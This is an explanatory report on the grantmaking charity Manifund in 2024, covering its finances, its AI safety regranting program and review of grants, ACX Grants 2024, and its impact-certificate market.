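# Manifund in 2024: regranting, ACX Grants and EA Community Choice

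## Manifund's staff, finances and place among funders

Manifund is a small charity in San Francisco that runs a website for grants. People post proposals on the site, donors and advisers discuss them in the comments, and the payments are public. Manifund developed around effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Much of its money has gone to AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2024, its second year as a grants platform, Manifund gave budgets to six AI safety experts, handled a round of grants chosen by the blogger Scott Alexander, and ran a matching round for small donors from the EA community.

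### From play money to grants

The charity behind Manifund is older than the Manifund website. Its legal name is Manifold for Charity, after Manifold, a company that Austin Chen and two partners started in December 2021. Manifold runs prediction markets, where users bet on future events with a play currency called mana. It set up the charity in 2022 so that traders could turn their mana into real donations, and the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the crypto exchange FTX, gave $500,000 to fund those donations. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy estate later went to court to recover the money. In autumn 2026 Chen wrote that most of the grant had gone to charities, that Manifund had offered to return the rest, and that the case was still ongoing.

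The grants platform began in early 2023 with a request from Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and wanted to try out impact certificates on a small round of forecasting grants. Investors fund a charitable project by buying impact certificates, which are shares in any prize a funder may later award the project for its results. Manifold's programmers were busy, so Chen hired Rachel Weinberg on a six-week contract. They had a working site within two weeks, Weinberg's contract turned into a full-time job, and she and Chen became Manifund's founders.

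Weinberg and Chen also married in 2023, and their relationship drew criticism. Manifund had given each of them $50,000 to hand out. Under its announcement of the program, an anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg was young, had no record as a grantmaker and seemed to owe her budget to her relationship with Chen, and wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen answered that he had checked the hire with Alexander and the charity's advisers, and that both founders needed real budgets to learn what using their product was like for a grantmaker. His point about the advisers concerned her job, not her budget. Another commenter had some sympathy for a smaller sum, $5,000 or $10,000. In its tax filing for 2024, Manifund still reported having no written conflict-of-interest policy.

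### The path of a grant

Manifund distributed most of its money in 2023 through regranting. A donor's money is split into budgets for regrantors, who each recommend grants without a committee. The FTX Future Fund had pioneered the method in 2022. Manifund added an open call, in which anyone can post a proposal for regrantors and the public to fund.

A 2024 proposal sought at least $8,000 to update a yearly overview of AI safety research. Neel Nanda, one of that year's six regrantors, provided the full minimum, and Manifund's *5 homegrown EA projects, seeking small donors* reprinted his reasons. Nanda thought such collections help newcomers mostly by listing the areas worth thinking about, with key links, and the applicant had convinced him that enough people still read the previous edition to justify updating it.

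A pledge like Nanda's is paid only after the grantee signs a grant agreement, Manifund countersigns it, and staff approve the grant as legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. The money then goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. The donor has already given the money to Manifold for Charity, so a regrantor can only recommend grants, and staff sometimes refuse them. At the end of 2023, several regrantors rushed to use up their budgets and offered more than the pool held. Staff turned down two grants they would have approved at other times.

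At launch, Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks for most regrants. In early 2024, however, problems with the payment processor Mercury delayed a few ACX grants by four to five weeks.

Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. It told people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. One commenter, who had served on another EA fund, thought that some details, such as medical expenses, should stay private. Another pointed out that public applications expose people with rare names more than people with common ones, because they are easier to find by searching for their names. Chen thought that almost nothing should be private, but he put the chance that Manifund would change this policy within a year at about 30%.

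### Income and spending

In its first year as a platform, Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects, according to its review of 2023. Nearly all of this was grants, and the 34 projects that sold impact certificates received about $45,000 in total. Technical AI safety accounted for 27 projects and $1.57 million, about three quarters of the money, though one project can count under several causes. The staff consisted of Weinberg, who worked full time, and Chen, who worked about half time.

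In 2024, Manifund depended heavily on an anonymous donor it calls "D", who paid for the five largest regranting budgets, a pool of $1.4 million. Manifund paid for eleven smaller budgets itself, mostly from a general support grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About forty individuals gave a total of $95,000 to projects in the open call. Manifund had hoped that outside donors would also add to the regrantors' budgets, but hardly any did.

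Manifund reported paying $3.12 million in grants in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. This is the best total for the year and comes from the charity's tax filing, available on Siviq, a site that republishes data on US nonprofits.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.04 million | $4.22 million |
| Grants paid | $2.49 million | $3.12 million |
| Pay | $83,000 | $118,000 |
| Other expenses | $53,000 | $172,000 |
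| Net assets at year's end | $0.87 million | $1.68 million |

For 2023, the filing shows about $430,000 more in grants than the review does. Donations by Manifold's traders, which the review treats as a separate program, may explain part of the gap. The two filings show a total of $5.6 million in grants over two years, which fits Manifund's statement in early 2025 that it had moved more than $5 million.

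Of the 2024 grants, about $1.58 million went to American organizations, $1.13 million to individuals in the US and $0.42 million abroad. The individuals' share seems high for a charity, but it fits the applicants Manifund sought, who were researchers working alone or people with a project and no organization yet. The largest sum to an organization was $280,000 for MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

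How much Manifund earned for itself is harder to pin down. Chen has described it as living mainly off a 5% fee on the money it matches with projects. On D's original $1.5 million such a fee comes to $75,000, and on all the grants of 2024 it would come to about $156,000. The second number is an upper estimate, because Manifund may not have charged the fee on everything, and the filing has no separate line for fee income. Two other sources of income do appear there. The Curve, a conference on AI that Manifund ran in 2024, brought in $168,000 and cost $162,000, so it roughly broke even. Investment income was $114,000, nearly enough to cover the year's pay. (Manifund had experimented with this side of its finances before. In 2023 it made two loans of $300,000 each, one to the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure and one to a trading firm that belonged to Marcus Abramovitch, who was also one of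 its regrantors.)

Manifund could probably spend little of its $811,000 surplus freely, because it classed all of its net assets at the end of 2024 as donor-restricted, meaning that donors had set conditions on their use. It also reported that no outside accountant had reviewed or audited its accounts. Doubts about its controls arose during that year's matching round.

In its *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, from early 2024, Manifund asked for $500,000 to support a staff of four or five and set a goal of moving $10 million to $100 million that year. The grants it paid came to less than a third of the low end of that range. The request was also large for Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors who support organizations that help other charities, which expected to give between $500,000 and $3 million to all applicants in the round. Whatever the outcome of the application, Manifund's pay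 bill of $118,000 was too small for a staff of four or five.

### Who worked there

Saul Munn joined in early 2024 as the first new full-time employee, running strategy and operations. He had cofounded a forecasting tournament for university students and worked on Manifold's 2023 conference. Manifund hired two consultants that spring. Dave Kasten interviewed leaders of charities outside EA to find out whether impact certificates might interest them. Lily Jordan wrote explanations of how Manifund works, improved the site and set up the micro-regrantors, a group of volunteers who each had $500 to invest in ACX projects.

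Chen left Manifold on April 2, 2024. In *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, Chen (2024) explains that he found the work repetitive and the growth targets uninspiring. He had also come to think that a yes-or-no market yields too little information to guide decisions, and Manifold's own team did not run the company on its markets. He also expected AI to take over most forecasting. He planned to concentrate on Manifund in the longer term but admitted that he did not yet know which of its programs he would focus on.

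After Chen left Manifold, Manifold and Manifund no longer shared any employees, and their finances had always been separate. Manifund considered a new name to make the separation clear but kept the old one.

In 2023 Manifund's board consisted of Chen, Barak Gila and Vishal Maini. Gila and Maini had joined when the charity only passed on traders' donations. By the 2024 filing, Ross Rheingans-Yoo had replaced Gila. Manifund reported no pay for any of the three directors, and Chen later said he had never taken a salary there.

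Manifund's staff and activities had changed by early 2025. It had put $300,000 into Mox, a shared workspace and events venue in San Francisco. Chen's *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF* (2025) names three people who worked on the venue with him: Rachel Shu, Mattie Reyes and Ara Hao. It also mentions about three other full-time staff on Manifund's remaining projects, without naming them. Munn wrote in the comments as a member who paid $280 a month for a desk, so he had probably left Manifund's staff by then. Weinberg is not listed on the Mox team, but she may still have worked for Manifund. Manifund's website in November 2026 lists a team of two, Chen and Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister firm Alameda Research.

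### The larger funders

Manifund was small compared with the funders its applicants would otherwise have approached. The biggest is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described Open Philanthropy's first decade as one spent learning how to give away billions of dollars.

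The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. Several advisers estimate what each applicant could do with different amounts, and software uses their estimates to divide the money. EA Funds is a set of funds open to public donations, including an Animal Welfare Fund, an EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI safety and on reducing other risks to humanity's future. The Long-Term Future Fund made the grants most like Manifund's. Between January 2022 and April 2023, its mostly part-time staff recommended more than 300 grants totaling about $13 million.

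Manifund justified its existence by arguing that small projects wait too long for funders like these and learn too little from them. In a 2023 application, it told Open Philanthropy that it would move quickly, publish every write-up, treat applicants better and leave decisions to people who knew the field. The evidence that it was faster is suggestive at best. The Long-Term Future Fund's measured median response time in that period was 29 days, while the two-week figure for Manifund is only what it expected at launch.

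Manifund's favorite example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Four of its regrantors gave Timaeus $143,000 in August 2023. They were the group's first funders, though not its biggest, and their money let it start months earlier, according to Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* reports that Timaeus later merged with another organization and won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The outcome is impressive, but Manifund chose it from several years of grants for a fundraising appeal, and a larger funder might have found Timaeus anyway.

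Anyone can check how open Manifund is by reading its grant write-ups. Manifund said in 2025 that it published more detail per grant than any other AI safety funder. It also thought that public comments by two of its regrantors had probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger funder.

Few institutions funded Manifund itself. In 2023 it pitched Open Philanthropy, the grants program Lightspeed and the startup incubator Y Combinator, all without success. Chen wrote in 2026 that neither Coefficient Giving nor most other philanthropic funders had ever given Manifund a grant. He estimated that Manifund had moved about $10 million in a year when EA as a whole moved between $1 billion and $10 billion. He thought its share was larger among the earliest-stage AI safety projects.

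Other funders were more willing to work with Manifund than to fund it. In under two weeks, Weinberg built a dashboard for EA Funds where applicants could check the progress of their applications. The two organizations also discussed using a common application form and merging their financial operations, and in 2024 they were still looking for ways to combine EA Funds' experience in judging grants with Manifund's software. EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to be retroactive funders in the ACX impact market, paying for results after the work was done. Manifund's 2024 grants also included $106,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund.

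Manifund saw another opportunity in fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives tax-deductible gifts for a project that is not one. In spring 2024 it was in talks about this with the magazine Asterisk, the campaign group PauseAI and the forecasting organization Sage. It already did this informally for many projects on its site, and other sponsors appear throughout its grant list. Money for AI Safety Camp, for instance, went to a charity called Ashgro. A formal service would have given Manifund the same role as Ashgro and a steadier income than one-off rounds could. The 2024 filing lists PauseAI's American branch, at least, as a charity in its own right.

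### Manifest 2024

Manifund's staff spent part of the spring working on Manifest, a festival for people interested in forecasting and prediction markets. Weinberg and Munn led the 2024 edition, which ran from June 7 to 9. Manifund called it more of a Manifold event in spirit. Manifund's filing for that year lists income from only one conference, The Curve, so the money for Manifest presumably went through Manifold's books.

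The event is best known for a dispute over its speakers. Critics objected to guests they associated with claims about race and genetics, especially Richard Hanania, a political commentator who had written racist articles under a pen name in his twenties and disowned them in 2023. They thought inviting such guests gave them respectability in a community that influences where a lot of charitable money goes, and signaled to those the guests had insulted that they were less welcome.

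Chen had personally invited Hanania and still defended the choice in 2026. He felt "somewhat vindicated" because Hanania had since spoken up for EA causes such as shrimp welfare, supported immigration, decried racism and criticized much of what President Trump did. Chen believed that meeting a trans person at Manifest had led Hanania to reconsider some of his views, though Chen did not want much credit for the change. He also still found some of Hanania's posts inflammatory and distasteful. If Chen is right about the change, it is evidence that the invitation did some good. It does not address the complaint about people who stayed away, and the organizers could not have known in June 2024 how Hanania would later act.

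## AI safety regranting: budgets held by six experts

In spring 2024 Manifund began a second year of AI safety regranting, with about $1.6 million for six people to grant to others. Manifund chose Adam Gleave, head of the research nonprofit FAR AI; Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS); Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic; Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness; Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS; and Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind.

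### The rules

Donors set each regrantor's budget. Under Manifund's 2023 launch plan, donors could raise the budgets of regrantors who did well or pick new ones who shared their values. By early 2025, anyone giving about $50,000 or more could also nominate regrantors. Manifund asks large donors to cover its 5% fee.

Regrantors publish an explanation of every grant, usually covering the main points in its favor, their reservations, how they chose the amount, and any personal, professional or financial ties to the recipient. These explanations can be frank. In 2023, Gleave granted $10,530 for introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to understanding neural networks, but warned readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the theory.

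Regrantors can give the money to charities, individuals and, after extra checks, companies, but generally not to political campaigns or lobbying. Manifund may veto a grant for any reason, though it expects to defer to regrantors most of the time. Regrantors may in some circumstances fund projects they advise or work on. Manifund holds these grants to a stricter standard, which its rules do not define, and generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

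### The case for regranting, and what happened in 2023

Manifund's main argument for regranting is that experts know things donors cannot easily find out. For example, Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, at MATS. A donor could learn from public sources that Hubinger was a good researcher, but not which of his former students deserved money.

Regrantors can also move quickly and approach people who have not applied. In 2025 Manifund said it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of a recommendation. It also expected one person accountable for a grant to make bolder choices than a committee would.

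Manifund tested this in the first year with two groups of regrantors. The anonymous donor D chose five prominent experts, who could each give up to about $400,000 from a shared pool. Manifund's own eleven regrantors had about $50,000 each. Both groups and D's $1.4 million were part of the 2023 program, not the 2024 one.

The eleven regrantors were much more active, initiating 11 grants and supporting 41, while D's five experts initiated 5 and supported 15 with over three times as much money. Manifund thought D's experts were busy and that $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Hubinger, the exception, made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget.

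Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave made the rush of grants at the end of 2023, when much of D's pool was still unspent. Manifund concluded that they could have made better grants, or the same grants sooner, and that a New Year deadline had encouraged them to wait. The budgets also exceeded the pool, since five limits of $400,000 add up to $2 million. Gleave had used $35,530 of his $400,000 when the remaining $364,470 went back to Manifund in spring 2024.

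### The 2024 budgets

D probably paid for most of the 2024 round, though Manifund's announcement does not name the donor. D had been open to renewing the program, the new total was close to the $1.5 million D had first offered, and four of the six regrantors had held D's budgets the year before. Of the other two, Kidd moved up from one of the $50,000 budgets and Nanda was new.

Kidd received $250,000 and Gleave $225,000. That leaves about $1.1 million for the other four, or $280,000 each if split equally. Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner later made single grants of $250,000 and $200,000, so their budgets were at least that large.

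Kidd had given about $162,600 to 21 projects by the end of the year, and 13 of them got $5,000 or less. His largest grant, $39,000, let a writer work full time for six months on an AI safety textbook. He also paid $14,901 for a part-time training course in Australia, his home country, because he thought he knew the local talent better than other funders did. When a conference on AI and animals asked for $5,500, he gave $1,500, roughly in proportion to the share of its program about possible AI sentience.

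Gleave had spent $102,102 by about November 2024. He gave $50,000 to Timaeus, which he advised informally, and $38,952 to Alex Lintz, who had tried to start an organization and lost funding he had good reason to expect. The grant to Lintz paid for work already done, which Gleave said he would not normally fund. The rest covered two conference trips and a stay in Montreal for researchers starting a new project.

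Regrantors probably gave between $600,000 and $900,000 in 2024, though the total can only be estimated. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a dashboard of all its regrants, shows $5.1 million by mid-2026, including $2.0 million in the cycle that began in April 2025. Subtracting that $2.0 million and the roughly $1.9 million given in 2023 leaves about $1.2 million for January 2024 through March 2025, or three quarters of the new money. At least $300,000 of it went out in early 2025, and Hendrycks made his $250,000 grant around the turn of the year.

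Kidd and Gleave both kept spending their 2024 budgets in 2025, so the end of the year was no longer a hard deadline. In April 2025 Kidd still had about $62,000, more than half of it in pending offers.

### Manifund reviews its grants

In April 2025 Manifund published a review by Jesse Richardson, a new employee, of six past regrants. He said he had low confidence in his judgments, but he thought the first three regrants in this table were excellent and the last three were a poor fit for regranting.

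| Project | Regrantors | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Hubinger, Kidd, Weinberg, Abramovitch | $143,200 | August 2023 |
| ChinaTalk | Becker, Hubinger | $37,000 | September 2023 to August 2024 |
| Shallow review of AI safety | Nanda, Kidd | $9,000 | Late 2024 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark | Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | January 2025 |
| CAIS's publication | Hendrycks | $250,000 | Winter 2024–25 |
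| SaferAI | Gleave | $100,000 | February 2025 |

Nanda gave the first $8,000 for the shallow review, a yearly overview of AI safety research, and Kidd added $1,000. Open Philanthropy then gave $5,000 after an employee saw the proposal in a Manifund post. Other donors gave $12,000. In 2026 Manifund wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded "the rest", which leaves out those other donors. The review appeared in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong as the previous one. Its author had also planned a polished version for policymakers, but Open Philanthropy declined to pay for it. Richardson would still have made the grant, but Nanda was less sure it had been a good one.

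ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had two part-time staff and an annual budget of $35,000 before its first regrant. Joel Becker, one of the 2023 regrantors, argued that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. ChinaTalk had received $17,000 by spring 2024, so about $20,000 of the total came later. Its audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. The regrants plausibly helped, since they were large compared with its budget and let its founder do less paid consulting, but it is unclear how much of the growth would have happened anyway.

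Aschenbrenner gave his $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* contains only a short public description because Epoch did not want competitors to copy the idea. Aschenbrenner, who planned to help mentor the pilot, argued that better tests would help policymakers anticipate AI progress. Chen approved the grant, though he would have liked a fuller explanation.

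Richardson objected that secrecy kept other funders from learning about the project, and that one regrantor had spent a lot on an organization with plenty of support. He also worried that companies could use new benchmarks to train more capable models. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems. Kidd, replying to a critic, saw this as a reason to fund Epoch, since money from Manifund could make it less dependent on OpenAI.

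Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication started by CAIS, the organization he directs, and later became the publication's editor-in-chief. It launched in April 2025 as AI Frontiers. In Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, he pointed to the team's experience in journalism and its contacts among researchers. Richardson liked the early articles but objected to funding the publication from a regranting budget. He argued that donors who value CAIS's work can give to it directly, while those who give Hendrycks a budget want him to find good work elsewhere.

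AI Frontiers was only two weeks old, and Hendrycks thought Manifund should instead have looked at his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark, which was similar but had had time to show results. Manifund dates that $190,000 grant to January 2024, so it probably came from the 2023 pool. It helped pay for about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, which became a standard test for methods that remove such knowledge from AI models. Hendrycks had a fair point about timing, but Richardson's objection would apply even if AI Frontiers became a great success.

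SaferAI, a French organization that works on AI risk management, got $100,000 from Gleave. Richardson feared that it was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders and noted that it already had several funders. Gleave defended the grant, saying that very few AI policy groups had gained traction in the EU, that SaferAI was the only one he could think of in France, and that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

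Chen noticed that the three grants Richardson had doubts about were each for at least $100,000, went to an established organization and came from a single, very busy regrantor. He did not think the grants were bad, and said that busy people are often busy because they are good. He had also seen regrantors wait for one another to fund projects that everyone liked, such as Timaeus.

### Do regrants reach what larger funders miss?

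Manifund wants its regrants to be counterfactual, meaning that the work would otherwise not happen, or would happen later. The Epoch grant is hard to defend on that ground. Aschenbrenner said that Epoch had other funding, but none for this benchmark. However, Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $1 million in general support from two other donors in the same month, and an organization can usually spend general support on whatever it thinks most important.

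Kidd often considered whether a project would have been funded without his grant. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a program that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, but admitted that the grant was "not very counterfactual" because PIBBSS had a large budget and a good record. He made a stronger case for the textbook, which he thought Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were unlikely to support. The travel grants also probably covered expenses that other funders would not have. For example, Gleave paid for one conference trip because bureaucratic problems kept the researcher's employer from covering it.

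SaferAI was established and had other funders, but it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, so even a large grant from a regrantor could be useful. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund part of the shallow review once someone there saw the proposal. In that case, Manifund helped a larger funder find a project.

The claim is more convincing for the small grants than for the large ones. Epoch and CAIS together received $450,000, more than a third of the estimated spending from January 2024 through March 2025. But the evidence on the small grants comes mostly from the people who made them. A better test would be to follow the applicants whom regrantors turned down and count how many found money elsewhere.

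### The 2025 round

Manifund raised $2.25 million for its next round and announced ten initial regrantors shortly before it published Richardson's review. Nanda was the only one of the six 2024 regrantors among them, although Kidd also made dozens of grants in the new round.

The new criteria addressed most of the problems of the first two years. Manifund looked for people who could spend at least five hours a month on regranting and mostly avoided those who had other money to give away. It also wanted people from more places and fields. Budgets started at about $100,000, and Manifund encouraged grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to people the regrantors knew but larger funders did not. It was less keen on grants to organizations that had already raised $1 million. For example, it was less excited about Hubinger's gift to MATS than about his grants to the people he had mentored there.

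Regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026, an average of about $14,000. Four grants of at least $100,000 made up a quarter of the money, whereas the grants to Epoch, CAIS and SaferAI had made up nearly half of the estimated total for the previous 15 months. The biggest recipient was Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. It got $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Nanda.

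Manifund later relaxed some of its criteria. In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), it welcomed professional grantmakers and said even quite busy people could do well if their jobs brought them good opportunities. It listed Gleave and Hendrycks among the people it would like back. By November 2026, however, Gleave was no longer active on the site, according to his profile.

### Did Timaeus repay the whole program?

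Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues that the early grants to Timaeus were worth more than everything Manifund had spent on regranting. It treats Timaeus like a startup with investors, crediting it with 20% of the $160 million that went to Resolution, the organization Timaeus merged into in June 2026. That share is $32 million, about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023. At the same multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the program's whole budget to date of $5.2 million.

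The 20% share is a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and the argument would still work at 14%. The calculation also ignores dilution, which is a bigger problem. When a startup sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three following years, the regrantors' stake would be worth about $3.9 million, less than the program's budget.

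The comparison with a startup is also loose. Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it, but the $160 million is money that Resolution still has to spend well. It shows that a large funder has confidence in the group, which is some evidence of good research but doesn't measure the research's benefits. Richardson also thought that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund. If so, the regrantors gave Timaeus an earlier start and more security, and the calculation greatly overstates their contribution.

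The grant dates from August 2023, so it isn't evidence of how well the 2024 regrantors did. Only two of the six entries on Manifund's 2026 list of its greatest successes include any money from 2024: the WMDP grant in January and the later part of ChinaTalk's funding. The 2024 grants have had less time to succeed, and most of them were small. In summer 2024, Gleave granted $50,000 to Timaeus, which already had larger backers.

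## ACX Grants 2024: direct grants and an impact market

Scott Alexander chose the projects for ACX Grants 2024 with the help of evaluators, and he and other donors funded them. Manifund collected the donations, posted the proposals on its website and paid the grantees. After a year of regranting, it found this work fairly simple. The biggest chore was collecting money from various donor-advised funds, which are accounts where people set aside money for charity before deciding where it should go. The experimental part of the round was an impact market that Manifund ran for proposals Alexander had turned down.

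### The direct grants

In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander offered $250,000 of his own money, made mostly from cryptocurrency during the boom. Other people had promised about $70,000, and he expected to make 10 to 15 grants. More donors then joined, some contributing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in early 2024 he announced 33 grants. Manifund puts the total at $1.35 million, while the amounts in Alexander's announcement add up to $1.31 million.

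About half the grants were for $30,000 or less, and five grants of $100,000 made up nearly two fifths of the money. One of the five helped build a campus for the African School of Economics in Zanzibar. Alexander also gave $80,000 to a Dutch laboratory working on an artificial kidney, $20,000 to an inventor who wants to kill mosquitoes with small drones, and $13,000 to two economics students who planned to study lead battery recycling in Nigeria.

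Alexander consulted specialists in biology, global health and animal welfare, and sent short lists of proposals to a few dozen other people. But he made the choices himself, and some were personal. He gave $20,000 to a project ranking fertility clinics, although his evaluators disagreed about whether it was an effective use of charity. A $1,000 grant for a campaign about runaway minors was a birthday present for a friend, paid for by other friends.

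Only about a tenth of the money, $131,000, went to work on AI. Apart Research, which trains and supports new AI safety researchers, received $59,000. The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop received $40,000 for follow-up research by its participants, and the Tarbell Fellowship, which supports early-career journalists, received $32,000, mainly for its AI program. Including the $65,000 for Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group that later described its focus as AI safety policy, raises the share to 15%.

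Alexander mostly avoided proposals on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because he found them hard to judge and worried about conflicts of interest. He liked the workshop partly because its organizers would choose the research projects for him. He advised alignment researchers he had not funded to try a grants program at OpenAI.

### How the impact market worked

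Alexander had received 351 proposals, so more than 300 remained. He hoped that investors would find good projects among them and that larger funders would later pay for the successes.

For example, Alexander rejected an applicant's proposal to give students in Bangalore copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that has drawn many readers into the EA and rationalist communities. He had seen people get angry when someone spent charity money on this before, and he did not want them to be angry at him. But he thought he could buy the certificate without looking crazy if an investor paid for the books and someone then showed that they had done good.

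Applicants had to opt in to the impact market. About 140 qualified and were interested, but only 44 had signed the documents when the market opened on March 7, 2024. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* eventually listed 53 projects. The organizers promised to screen out any that might do serious harm. An investor in such a project can lose only the stake but can make a large profit if the project happens to go well, so a market may reward reckless investments.

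Each founder named a minimum, the least money the project needed to start. Investors then bid for shares in an auction, which could raise more than the minimum. The auction also set the project's valuation, the total price of all its shares. Founders kept the shares they did not sell.

Suppose investors pay $5,000 for a 25% share of a project valued at $20,000. If a retroactive funder later awards the project $40,000, the investors receive $10,000 and the founder receives the other $30,000. If no funder pays, the investors' shares are worth nothing.

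Investors could not keep the $10,000, though, because a real stock market needs approval from US regulators. Manifund had avoided this requirement in its first test by admitting only wealthy investors, one of whom made 25 times the original stake. In 2024 it let anyone invest but paid all returns in charitable dollars, which investors could only give to other projects. The original investment counted as a tax-deductible donation to Manifund.

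### What the funders had promised

Five funders expressed interest in paying prizes: the next ACX Grants round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and three parts of EA Funds (the Long-Term Future Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund). Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, according to Manifund, but they had not set any aside for certificates, so successful projects would have to compete with new applicants for the same money.

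The funders were supposed to treat a finished project like a new proposal that was certain to succeed. In Alexander's example, if the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for the conference once it has gone well.

This rule is hard to apply to a project the funder would never have supported. A commenter on Manifund's announcement imagined one that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of producing $100 worth of good. A funder would reject it because its expected value is only $1, but a well-informed investor might know that its chances were better. One reply suggested that the funder pay the full $100 if the project succeeded, but added that each funder might handle such cases differently. The commenter worried that investors would bid expecting one rule and be paid under a less generous one. The worry was reasonable,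 because the market was meant for projects that funders had underrated.

In *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025), Alexander agreed that there was a problem, calling the promised standard "meaningless/underspecified" because evaluators would know how the projects had turned out. He considered simply asking experts what the results were worth. He also considered tricking them into judging a finished project as if it were new, but could not think of how to do it.

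The same commenter thought the market would make good projects too expensive. A funder can pay $1 to support a project that produces $10 worth of good, but might have to pay $10 for its certificate. One of the micro-regrantors answered that Alexander had already declined the chance to buy these projects cheaply. That is a good answer for ACX Grants, but the other four funders may not have seen the proposals before.

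Investors faced risks even if the pricing was fair. Alexander said he would not buy a certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, so a project that achieved some of its goals could still pay investors nothing. Most projects also had only one or two plausible buyers. Manifold Markets' *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* had sought funders interested in biology, social science and forecasting, but the five that joined, apart from ACX Grants itself, mostly supported the usual EA causes. Lily Jordan, a consultant for Manifund, recommended a proposed journal on new approaches to psychiatry but could name only ACX Grants and perhaps the EA Infrastructure Fund as buyers.

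### Twelve projects find investors

Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, an average of roughly $4,000 each, which was enough for every one of them to reach its minimum funding. The projects had a combined valuation of about $200,000, so investors bought a stake of about a quarter overall. The direct grants totaled 27 times the amount invested.

According to Manifold's prediction market *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, the projects that reached their minimum funding included the Harry Potter books, the psychiatry journal, the first year of the group AI Safety Tokyo, and a plan to turn a hybrid car into a generator and wood chipper for use after a global disaster.

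Halfway through, Manifund saw that few people were investing and recruited the micro-regrantors. It received 26 applications within days and accepted 24. Anton Makiievskyi, one of the donors behind the direct grants, funded a $500 budget for each of them and gave another $5,000 to a participant named Jason after reading his comments on the proposals. Together this comes to $17,000, the amount Manifund says the group helped allocate. As much as a third of the money in the market may therefore have come from him, and there were even fewer ordinary investors than one would guess from the total.

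The micro-regrantors mostly enjoyed the work. The 17 who answered a survey rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average, and project founders seemed to like talking with them. But most projects needed more than $500, so the micro-regrantors had to pool their money, and few used the chat channel set up for this. Some found the auction and valuations extremely confusing, and others strongly disliked being asked to look for profit. Manifund still called the program a huge success, which seems fair if the aim was to get people to read proposals carefully. The program did less to show that certificates could attract investors.

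### Why Manifund lost enthusiasm

Manifund rated its 2023 work on impact certificates 7 out of 10. By spring 2024 it was less excited, because investors were hard to find and it still had no example of certificates leading to better funding decisions.

Some of the problems were specific to the ACX market. Alexander had already funded many of the obviously good projects, and the remaining projects ranged from biology to education and were hard to compare. Manifund had also given investors less guidance about what would win a prize than in any of its earlier rounds. But it had run into similar problems in two smaller programs.

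The Manifold Community Fund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that served users of the prediction market site, between November 2023 and February 2024. The prize funder was Manifold itself, and the projects had a common theme. Manifund also tried to fix several weaknesses of its earlier markets:

- Evaluators offered to buy certificates every month, so that founders would get regular feedback. The comments were useful, but the offers covered only work already done, and nobody accepted one until the last round. Staff also tired of judging, and the final evaluations came a month late.
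- Software stood ready to buy or sell shares at any time, since investors had rarely traded with one another. People traded more, but they could not bet against a project unless they already owned shares in it, and every project ended up overpriced.
- Founders set their own price and funding goal instead of holding an auction. This was simpler to explain but forced them to guess how much they could ask for, and it seemed to confuse people more.

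The best projects in the fund had received no money from investors in advance. Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked just as well.

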